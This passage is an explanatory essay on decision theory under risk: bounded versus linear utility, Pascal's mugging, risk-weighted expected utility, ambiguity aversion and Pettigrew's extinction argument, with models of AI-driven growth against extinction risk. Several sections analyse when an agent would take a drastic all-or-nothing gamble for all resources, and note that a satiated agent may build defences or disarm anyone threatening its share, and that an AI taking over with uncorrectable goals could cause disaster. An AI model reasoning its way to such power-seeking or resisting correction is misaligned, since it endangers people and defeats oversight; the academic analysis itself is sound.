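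These examples are evidence against a simple sum, but they give little support for diminishing returns from resources. There are so many possible happy lives that an agent that discounts only exact duplicates can use all the reachable resources on lives that differ from one another, and its utility remains proportional to its resources. Mennen would discount lives gradually, according to how similar they are, because a chain of imperceptible differences can connect two completely different experiences, with no natural place to draw a line. On this view total value does level off as the universe fills up, but nobody has a measure of similarity from which to calculate how soon.

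Suffering is also a problem for this view. A pig on a factory farm is no better off if the pig in the next stall feels exactly the same. If an agent discounts repeated happiness but not repeated misery, its utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, so it will still make enormous sacrifices to avoid a tiny chance of some vast disaster.

### Mennen's argument against linear utility

In *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis*, Mennen defines the hypothesis as the claim that the value of adding a person with given experiences does not depend on the state of the rest of the universe. One counterexample is the example gamble with p at 10%. The choice is between a guaranteed civilization of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives, and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The linear agent values the gamble ten times as highly as the guaranteed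 civilization, and the square-root agent is indifferent. Mennen thinks almost everyone would consider the gamble crazy.

Perhaps people just notice that 100 and 102 are close together. Intuitions about large numbers are bad, and we often overrule them. For example, 1,000 lives in danger can feel as urgent as 10,000, but few people defend that feeling after thinking about it. Mennen accepts that reflection can overrule a feeling, but wants a reason in each case. In this case, the reason is that both numbers are tiny compared with the world's population, so any smooth utility curve is nearly straight between them. That reason doesn't apply when the choice is about everyone who will ever live.

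The follow-up, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, makes a stronger argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about large numbers. Suppose a stranger claims to control the lives of N people, for some unimaginably large N, and demands $5. A popular reason to refuse is that in a world where one person holds power over N others, only about one person in N is in that position. The chance of being that person is then at most about 1/N, which cancels the factor of N in the stakes.

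Mennen replies that we must also consider larger worlds. If we imagine a world of N people in which all such strangers are lying, we can imagine another of N² people in which N strangers are honest and each controls N lives. The lives at stake in the larger world outweigh all the $5 payments wasted in the smaller one, so a policy of paying looks right. But we can also imagine a world of N² people in which every stranger lies, which makes refusing look right. A world of N³ people with honest strangers then makes paying look right again. Each new world is less probable than the last but matters more to a linear agent, so the running total never converges. Mennen compares it to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to add up to 0 or 1 depending on how we group the terms.

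Mennen concludes that the linear agent has no reason to pay or to refuse, because its expected utilities aren't defined. A bounded agent doesn't have this problem, since the contribution of ever less probable worlds shrinks to zero. A linear agent also avoids it if the total amount of whatever it values is finite, for example because a fixed quantity of measure is divided among experiences.

Leonard Savage's work on the foundations of decision theory also supports bounded utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's earlier theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, also covers lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, and it always yields a bounded utility function. One of Mennen's readers thinks this settles the question, because real choices have infinitely many possible outcomes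 and a utility function that fails for them is useless. Defenders of unbounded utility answer that no finite amount of evidence could convince an agent that it faced one of the lotteries where unbounded utility fails. This answer works for some artificial lotteries, but it doesn't help an agent whose starting beliefs already include worlds of every size.

### Concave, bounded and satiable agents

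Diminishing marginal utility doesn't solve the problem if utility has no upper bound. Like the logarithm, the square root gives the ordinary St Petersburg game a finite expected utility, but not a game whose prizes grow fast enough. If the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, their square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. There is such a game for every unbounded utility function.

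The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the trouble doesn't depend on expected utility theory. Take any agent that would exchange a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough prize. Find a prize x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some starting prize x₀, then a prize x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than having x₁ for certain, and so on. Now combine these chances into a single game that pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, and so on. The game is at least as good as any one of these chances alone, so it is better than every prize it can pay. Whatever the agent wins, it would hand the prize back for another go. The agent must give up one of two very plausible principles:

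- If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.
- If one option is better than every possible result of another, it is better than that other option. (Applied to this game, the principle makes the game better than itself.)

Such an agent would also give up any finite good for any chance at all of an infinite one. Bounded utility avoids both results.

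Satiable utility goes further and removes the desire for more once the agent has enough. An agent satiated at 1% of the reachable resources has no use for a second percent, but its utility is still linear in probability. Suppose it has its 1% and estimates a 99% chance of keeping it. Raising that chance to 99.9% adds only 0.009 on a scale where having enough is worth 1. But nothing else can increase its utility, so the agent will devote everything it can safely get to raising that probability. It may build defences and backups, or disarm anyone who could ever threaten its share.

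A satiated agent's willingness to gamble depends on how secure its current share is. In the example gamble, we assumed that the 1% was certain, so the agent never accepted. Suppose instead that the 1% is 99% secure and that owning everything would be 99.9% secure. If p is the chance of winning, the agent accepts when p × 0.999 is greater than 0.99, so it needs a 99.1% chance. If its small share is only 50% secure, it accepts at just over 50%. To stop caring about extra security at 99%, an agent would have to be satiable in probability itself, which breaks the independence axiom. Otherwise, to avoid drastic measures, it needs to care about something else they would harm, such as other people's shares.

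Agents close to a ceiling have a similar interest in remote possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that past generations also lived well, but can't rule out that someone forged the records to hide a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are genuine. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are forged. Let utility be 1 − e^(−x), with x at 30 if the past was good and 1 if it was bad. Suppose that the first policy adds 0.1 to x, the second adds 0.0001, and the chance of forgery is one in a million. The second policy then raises expected utility by about 4,000 times as much, because utility has appreciable room to rise only if the past was bad.

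### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Bounded value has problems of its own, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of avoiding them is also unattractive. In their main example, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

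Each trade looks excellent, but the whole series looks disastrous. If we accept every trade and keep our preferences transitive, we must prefer the last ticket to the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is almost the same as what Wilkinson calls Fanaticism. If we refuse a trade, and would refuse it however many extra years the devil offered for that slight loss of probability, we are timid. The remaining option is to give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse any of the three.

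The shapes of utility function differ a great deal in where they stop.

| Utility of x years | Trades accepted | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| x | all 50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| √x | all 50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| log(1 + x) | about 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 − e^(−x/100) | 3 | 99.7% |
| min(x, 100) | 2 | 99.8% |

The logarithmic agent seems moderate only because the devil multiplies the years by a constant. If he squared them at each trade after the first, the agent would accept every offer. The last two agents are timid, and under expected utility theory every timid agent has bounded utility.

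Timidity looks worst when the payoff was already unlikely. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. We can change the prize so that a win has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. That's surely better. We can repeat this change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may rank this no higher than the original raffle, in which case it must reject at least one of these small and apparently obvious improvements.

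A ceiling on value also makes choices depend on distant facts, as in the Egyptology objection. Beckstead and Thomas give an extreme example. One project has a tiny chance of creating n lives, and another has a chance a trillion times greater of creating a trillion times as many. A timid agent can still prefer the first if the second would succeed only in circumstances where an unreachable galaxy already contains enough good lives to bring the world close to the ceiling. It would be just as odd to call the relief of extreme poverty trivial because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

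Mennen thinks some dependence of this kind is reasonable. Suppose we can save either Alice or Bob, and a copy of Alice is already safely on the way to a distant planet. Bob will die unless we save him, while Alice will still have one life if we don't save her, which is a reason to save Bob. That seems fair for copies, but it gives no reason to neglect a stranger because other strangers are doing well.

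An agent that is unsure which theory of value is right may not be able to stay timid. If it takes expectations across theories, even a little confidence in a reckless one makes its choices reckless, because the enormous stakes in that theory outweigh everything else.

### Where the ceiling is

The case for a bound usually comes from absurdly large numbers, so it supports only the existence of a ceiling somewhere. We can infer very little from it about choices with ordinary or even astronomical stakes, because a bounded agent far from its ceiling is almost linear. If all the reachable resources would bring the agent only 1% of the way to its ceiling, it will refuse some of Pascal's muggers but still stake a whole civilization on a 2% chance of a large enough gain.

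A low ceiling changes the agent's choices, but it can also make the agent give up enormous gains to avoid tiny harms. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life come very close to the limit. One coin toss gives that many years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. An agent with this ceiling can prefer the first toss, even though the second offers 10⁷⁰ times as much happy life on heads and only one more second of misery on tails.

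So the arguments from infinite games and Pascal's mugger don't justify caution at the scale of the example gamble. To justify it, we need a reason to think that value levels off within the range of outcomes we could reach. The best candidates are the wish for something to survive and the declining worth of each additional similar life.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

Rabin (2000) argues in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that diminishing returns from wealth can't explain people's ordinary caution, so this caution may not be another reason to think that value diminishes. Many people turn down an even bet of losing $100 or gaining $110, and economists have long explained this by diminishing returns. But if an agent turns down that bet whatever its wealth, and its utility is a concave function of wealth, it must also turn down an even bet of losing $1,000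 or gaining any sum of money, however large.

An agent that refuses an even-odds bet of losing $10 or gaining $11 values each of the next 11 dollars, on average, at no more than 10/11 of the average value of the last ten it already has. If it would still refuse the bet however rich it became, each further 11 dollars are worth at most 10/11 of the 11 before them, so the value of a dollar falls at least geometrically. At $220 above its present wealth, an extra dollar is worth at most about 3/20 as much as one of those last ten, and at $880 it is worth at most about 1/2,000 as much. Added together, even infinitely many extra dollars are worth no more than 110 dollars valued at the average of those last ten. Losing $100 would remove more value than that, because the dollars further down are worth even more, so the agent refuses to risk $100 at even odds for any prize.

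| An agent that always refuses an even bet of … | also refuses an even bet of … |
|---|---|
| losing $100 or gaining $101 | losing $10,000 or gaining any sum |
| losing $100 or gaining $110 | losing $1,000 or gaining any sum |
| losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050 | losing $20,000 or gaining any sum |

The agent needn't refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. If it turns down a 50-50 bet of losing $100 or gaining $125 whenever it has less than $100,000, then at $90,000 it turns down a 50-50 bet of losing $600 or gaining $36 billion.

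Rabin prefers to explain small-scale caution by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same size. Diminishing returns from wealth remain a good explanation of why people insure their houses. But we can't infer how concave people's utility is from how they treat $100 bets, let alone extend the resulting curve to galaxies. The theorem also applies to artificial agents, whatever the units. If an agent with a concave utility always refuses a 50-50 bet of losing 0.01% of all reachable resources or gaining 0.011%, it will also refuse to risk 0.1% on a coin toss, however large the prize.

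### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) applies the same curves to a real decision with the form of the example gamble. A society must decide how much risk of human extinction to accept in return for faster growth from AI. In the simplest version of the model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and society chooses when to stop.

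People's utility from consumption c, with today's level set at 1, is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

or ū + log c when γ is 1. A larger γ means that the curve bends more sharply. Being dead has utility 0, and the constant ū determines how good it is to be alive. Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, since Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies about $250,000 for a year of life and they consume about $40,000.

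It is best for society to keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the ratio of the 10% annual growth to the 1% yearly risk of extinction. Under log utility this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. With γ at 2, life gains value much faster as people get richer, so society stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, the total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is best not to start at all under any of these curves. Jones says that the yearly risks are made up, so the contrast between the curves is more informative than any single figure.

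This logarithmic society accepts much more risk than the logarithmic agent that refused the example gamble at every p below 1, because that agent gave losing a utility of minus infinity. Jones gives death a utility of 0, only six units below the present, and logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so a large enough gain can add more than six units.

A richer version of the model has a single extinction risk at the start. If society declines to take the risk, it grows at the ordinary rate of 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

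| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little in the lower rows because utility has an upper bound. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so it cannot exceed 7, however much people consume. People today are already at 6. Even if the alternative were no growth, they should accept at most a one-in-seven risk in exchange for infinite consumption. Ordinary growth would provide part of the gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

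The last column shows that the acceptable risk depends heavily on which quantity has diminishing utility. Utility in the model is concave in consumption but linear in years of life. When AI also halves the death rate, the society with γ at 3 accepts an extinction risk of more than one in four. Jones notes that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people disagree. Those who think humanity's survival has value in itself should accept less risk than the table shows.

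In Jones's model, the danger ends once society has taken the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also includes later disasters. An AI that took over with good goals could still cause one years afterwards if circumstances changed and nobody could correct those goals. If each of four events has a 50% chance (powerful AI arrives, it takes over, its goals are bad, and good goals can't be corrected), the probability of doom is 19%. According to Growiec, the best policy in their model is to spend very heavily on reducing the risk, and in some cases not to build such AI at all.

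Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by counting only people who are already alive. They will all die eventually, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting even if extra years of life have diminishing value. According to the forum post *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he assumes a life without ageing would last about 1,400 years, and his results under diminishing value often favour a short pause.

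Even with diminishing value, a large risk of death can be worth taking when the sure option is so small compared with the prize. Suppose someone has 40 years left but could have 1,400 by taking a gamble that kills them immediately if it fails. If they value years linearly, they should accept up to a 97% risk of death. If their utility is the square root of the years they have left, the limit is 83%. If it is 1 − e^(−x/50), where x is the number of years left, a century gives them most of the maximum utility, but they should still accept a 45% risk.

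Counting future generations greatly changes the result in Jones's model. If γ is above 1 and AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as society's discount rate approaches zero. Extinction would prevent an endless succession of people from living, while AI could at most raise each person's utility to a ceiling they would have approached anyway.

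## Weighting probabilities unequally, and aversion to unknown odds

All the agents discussed so far multiply utilities by probabilities, and they are cautious only when their utility curves bend. Some economists and philosophers think an agent can also be cautious about the probabilities themselves without being irrational. It may value all the reachable resources exactly a hundred times as much as 1% of them, and still refuse a 5% chance of everything because it gives extra weight to ending up with nothing. A separate kind of caution applies when nobody knows the probabilities.

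### The Allais choices

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many people make in a way that violates expected utility theory. In the usual modern version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, with the following prizes.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
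| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because an 11% chance feels much like a 10% chance and D's prize is far larger. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Anyone who prefers A to B must have

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m), and so 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m).

But anyone who prefers D to C must have

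0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m).

No utility curve satisfies both. A and B pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. By the independence axiom, those tickets should not affect the choice within either pair, but for many people they do.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses to the common preferences. The first is to call them irrational. The second is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that ticket 100 under B brings "nothing, after giving up a certain million", which is worse than plain nothing. This makes the preferences consistent with expected utility theory, but if any feeling about a gamble can become part of its outcome, the theory rules out very little. The third is to reject the theory, as the philosopher Lara Buchak does in the book.

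### Weights that depend on rank

The obvious way to weight probabilities, replacing each p with something like p², fails because it can make an agent prefer an option that always pays less. An agent that used p² would value a coin toss between $99 and $100 at 0.25 × 99 + 0.25 × 100 = $49.75, so it would prefer $50 for certain to a lottery that never pays less than $99. Wakker, in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, argues that the sound method is the one the economist John Quiggin proposed in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982).

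Quiggin's method transforms the probability of getting *at least* a certain amount. Put the outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let r be a function that never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The value of the lottery is

u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent counts the worst outcome in full, since it will get at least that much, and then adds each possible improvement at a weight r(p) that depends on its probability p. With r(p) = p², the coin toss between $99 and $100 is worth 99 + 0.25 × 1 = $99.25. With r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Economists call such theories rank-dependent, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the outcomes as well as its probability.

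Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, applies the formula to someone choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximizer joins. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

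1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

and the person keeps the stable job. With r(p) = √p, which favours good outcomes, the start-up is worth 4.88.

The formula also fits the Allais choices. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has a utility of 2, and r(p) = p². Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, while C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.02. The agent therefore picks A over B and D over C, as many people do.

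### Buchak's defence

Quiggin's formula can be read as a description of how people behave. Buchak makes a stronger claim in her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, that people who choose this way are rational. She argues that a person's values and beliefs don't settle how far a better result in lucky circumstances makes up for a worse one in unlucky circumstances. One person may care most about securing a decent minimum and another about keeping a chance of something wonderful, and both can be choosing consistent means to their ends. In her view, even someone who maximizes expected utility has taken a position on this, by weighting every improvement exactly by its probability.

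She also proves a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, weaker than those of expected utility theory, we can work out its probabilities, its utilities (except for their zero and unit) and its risk function. The dispute is then about which axioms rationality requires. According to Wakker (1996), the theories differ over the sure-thing principle, by which a result two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Rank-dependent theories keep the principle only when the circumstances, ordered from worst result to best, come in the same order under both options. B gives its worst result on ticket 100 and C on tickets 1 to 89, so the restricted principle doesn't cover the Allais choices.

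Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes Rabin's calibration theorem as strong evidence that concave utility can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. Risk weighting avoids this problem. Suppose an agent values money linearly and gives a 50% chance of winning a weight of 45%. It refuses an even bet of losing $100 or gaining $110, because it wants a gain of more than $122. But it will risk $1,000 on an even bet for a gain of more than $1,222, whereas Rabin's concave agent would refuse that bet however large the gain.

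This constant ratio is also a weakness. *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) objects that neither Buchak's theory nor expected utility theory lets an agent's attitude to risk vary with the stakes. It seems reasonable to bet more cautiously when the stakes are larger, but Buchak's theory applies the same r whatever the stakes.

The other objection in *Rational risk-aversion* concerns Betweenness, the axiom that tossing a coin to choose between two equally good options should be just as good as either one. An agent that is linear in resources and has r(p) = p² values both a certain 25% of everything and a 50% chance of everything at 0.25. If a fair coin decides which it gets, it ends up with nothing, a quarter or everything, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. It values this at 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.19. The agent would therefore give up some resources to avoid a toss between two options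 it considers equally good, which is harder to defend than the Allais preferences. Critics also argue that such agents lose out over a series of choices, which Buchak denies. Easwaran (2026) has since extended her formula in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

### Telling the two cautious agents apart

In the example gamble, an agent with utility linear in resources and r(p) = p² has the same 10% threshold as the agent with square-root utility and undistorted probabilities. The two agents make the same choice between any sure share s and an all-or-nothing gamble, because p² > s and p > √s are the same condition.

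But suppose a fair coin is tossed first. On tails, the agent gets everything. On heads, it faces the example gamble, and it must commit to a choice before the toss. The square-root agent still requires a 10% chance, because its choice doesn't affect what happens on tails. For the risk-weighting agent, committing to the sure option is worth 0.01 + 0.5² × 0.99 = 0.2575. Committing to the gamble gives it everything with probability ½ + p/2, which is worth (½ + p/2)², and this is larger than 0.2575 once p is above about 1.5%. The threshold is lower because this agent values an extra percentage point of probability about a hundred times as much when its chance of the best outcome is already 50% as when that chance is near zero.

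The agents also respond differently to small even bets. Suppose each holds half of all the resources and might lose 1% of the total on a coin toss.

| Choice | Square-root utility | Linear utility, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Example gamble | accepts above p = 10% | accepts above p = 10% |
| Example gamble on heads, everything on tails | accepts above p = 10% | accepts above p = 1.5% |
| Even bet, losing 1% of the total | needs to gain more than 1.01% | needs to gain more than 3% |

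The square-root agent is almost risk-neutral about the small bet, as the 1 − e^(−αw) agent in Forethought's safety proposal would be about small sums. The risk-weighting agent requires a possible gain of three times its possible loss, however small the bet is.

### Ellsberg's urns

Risk weighting assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which it doesn't. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win a prize if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn at random. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) reports that people tend to prefer betting on the known urn, whichever colour they have to bet on, and that later experiments found the same tendency.

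No assignment of probabilities explains this pattern. If you would rather bet on red from the known urn, you must think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one. If you also prefer the known urn when betting on black, you must think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. A curved utility function can't explain the pattern either, because the only possible results are winning the prize and not winning it. Economists call unknown odds "ambiguity" or "Knightian uncertainty", and they call the preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion".

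Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave the best-known rule for such agents in 1989. The agent has a set C of probability distributions that it takes seriously, works out an option's expected utility under each, and values the option at the lowest:

V = min over P in C of E_P[u]

If the agent thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls in the unknown urn are red, it treats a bet on either colour as a 40% chance. If it tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name, it wins with probability 50% whatever the urn contains, so it would rather toss the coin than choose a colour itself. This preference violates the independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler replace with a weaker one.

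An agent with this rule becomes less cautious as it learns. Once it has counted the balls, only one distribution is left in C, so the agent maximizes expected utility. A risk-weighting agent with r(p) = p² is as cautious after the count as before.

Taking the worst case in C is extreme if C is wide. A milder rule averages the lowest and highest expected utilities, with more weight on the lowest.

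### Infra-Bayesianism

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators apply worst-case reasoning to learning. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. Its guarantees of good performance assume that the true hypothesis is on the list, but an agent can't expect this when the world is more complicated than the agent itself. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Kosoy present their theory as a solution to this problem.

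In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might give the odds of rain but not what other people will do. Such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the part it describes, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. An agent that has learned one true regularity can then use it to guarantee itself a minimum result, however the rest of the world behaves. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the theory's basic objects, infradistributions, generalize these sets, which in turn generalize ordinary probability distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage for these agents in the worst case.

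An agent that prepares for the worst case in a set of possibilities can choose badly if the set includes the wrong ones. Suppose it can't rule out a meteor destroying the world tomorrow. If it treats the meteor's probability as completely unknown, the worst case is that the meteor comes, so it spends today as if the world will end tomorrow. But it can also treat the meteor as a separate hypothesis with its own probability. If the agent's actions make no difference under that hypothesis, the meteor contributes the same amount to every option's value and doesn't affect the choice.

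### Drastic acts and unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion counts against whichever option has the unknown odds, which is not always the drastic act. Suppose an agent whose utility is linear in resources follows the maxmin rule. If its 1% share is secure and the chance of winning everything is somewhere between 0.5% and 20%, it treats the chance as 0.5% and refuses the example gamble. An agent that used the midpoint of about 10% would strongly prefer to gamble.

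Now suppose that the gamble has a known 0.5% chance of success, while the probability that the agent will keep its 1% share is somewhere between 10% and 100%. In the worst case, staying put is worth 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is less than the gamble's value of 0.005, so the maxmin agent gambles. An agent that uses the midpoint of 55% values staying put at 0.0055 and declines the gamble.

For a city near a restless volcano, unknown odds of an eruption are a reason to evacuate, while unknown odds that an untested drilling scheme will relieve the pressure are a reason not to drill. Longtermists think that our most urgent priorities concern the very long-run future, and they have faced the objection that nobody knows the odds of success for the projects they recommend. According to a summary of their case for longtermism, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill considered ambiguity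 aversion and concluded that it doesn't undermine their argument.

### Pettigrew's extinction argument

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that risk aversion could lead longtermists to favour hastening human extinction over delaying it. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), he accepts the longtermist's total utilitarian theory of value and changes only the decision theory. In his example, a donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end for humanity. Either gift changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. One unit of utility is a year of extremely happy life.

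The table gives Pettigrew's utilities and probabilities, with the weights that two risk functions produce from them.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight, r(p) = p^1.5 | Weight, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% | 98% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
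| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

With undistorted probabilities, the Happy Future Fund is clearly best. The happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, and a gift to the fund adds about a billion units of expected utility. With r(p) = p², the miserable future has 2,000 times the weight of the happy one. Slightly reducing the risk of the miserable future then matters more than everything else, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation is worth about 18 million units. The ranking also reverses with the milder r(p) = p^1.5.

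The risk-averse donor here treats extinction as the safe option, like the sure 1% in the example gamble, because something far worse could happen. Risk aversion therefore means avoiding catastrophe only when the catastrophe is the worst outcome under consideration. Buchak used the same decision theory to reach quite different advice in a 2019 lecture, which Pettigrew describes in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022). She argued that we should prioritize preventing extinction first, improving people's health today second, and raising the chance of a wonderful future third.

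So far, the argument applies only to risk-averse donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the case of a hiker leading a roped group towards a summit. If she falls, everyone falls. All eight hikers agree on how good the view would be and how bad an injury would be, but three are risk-averse enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though five would go on. He concludes that when our choices could harm others, we should combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who enjoys risk should perhaps support the Quiet End Foundation. Buchak's principle goes further, requiring us to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk when we don't know someone's actual attitude.

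Pettigrew doesn't recommend any of this. He hopes that the argument goes wrong somewhere, but says he can't find where.

### Replies

One way to avoid this result is to value the outcomes differently. Art and science might add goodness to a happy future without adding equal badness to a miserable one. If they made the happy future three times as good, the Happy Future Fund would rank first under r(p) = p^1.5. Under r(p) = p², they would have to make it about 900 times as good. Someone might also value humanity's survival for its own sake, whatever the quality of life. Pettigrew replies that we value humanity for what it could achieve, and that it never achieves this in the long miserable future.

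Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, deny that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They suppose that Ann and Bob both have preferences like those in the Allais choices. The first policy gives Ann a small benefit for certain and gives Bob a 1% chance of a large one. The second gives Ann a 1% chance of the large benefit, a 98% chance of the small one and a 1% chance of nothing, while Bob gets a 2% chance of the small benefit. Both prefer their own prospects under the first policy. But we can match up the chances so that, whatever happens, the two policies produce the same benefits and differ at most in who gets which. An impartial planner therefore has no reason to prefer either policy, so following everyone's risk attitudes conflicts with impartiality.

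Many people will share Pettigrew's intuition that the hikers' leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this intuition would be more naturally explained by a duty not to expose others to serious risks of harm without their consent, though they don't claim that the duty exists. Such a duty would also allow a doctor to perform a risky operation on a consenting patient whose attitude to risk is unknown.

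Future people raise a further difficulty, because our choices affect who will exist and what their attitudes to risk will be. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life and will grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting, while the other child's favours having the first, so if she should follow the attitude of whichever child she has, either choice will turn out to be wrong.

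These replies are mainly a problem for the extension to everyone. Against the original argument, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a donor who fears a long miserable future could work against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming instead. For the same reduction in the risk of misery, a donor with any attitude to risk would prefer to move that probability to better futures rather than to extinction. Hastening extinction would also probably require violence or environmental destruction, which could make a miserable future more likely. This is a good reason not to donate to any real Quiet End Foundation, but it doesn't show that a risk-averse total utilitarian would want humanity to continue if those alternatives were unavailable, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that it does.

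They also describe a case that casts doubt on the decision theory itself. Civilizations on two planets, ours and another, will both become utopias with probability 70% or both become dystopias with probability 30%. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², an agent that controls only our planet would rather end civilization here than take the risk. It can do so now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it end civilization on the other planet too. Ending ours now leaves the gamble on the other planet, worth −2. Waiting gives a 50% chance of two empty planets, worth 0, and a 50% chance of that same gamble. Yet the agent values waiting at −15.5, so it acts now. This again violates Betweenness, because mixing the gamble with an outcome the agent prefers lowers its value to the agent.

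## Treating quantum branch weight as probability

When a quantum device decides the example gamble in a many-worlds universe, an agent that knows the physics knows exactly what will happen. It will win in branches with a total weight of p and lose in the rest. All the branches are equally real, so it isn't obvious why the agent should care less about those with little weight.

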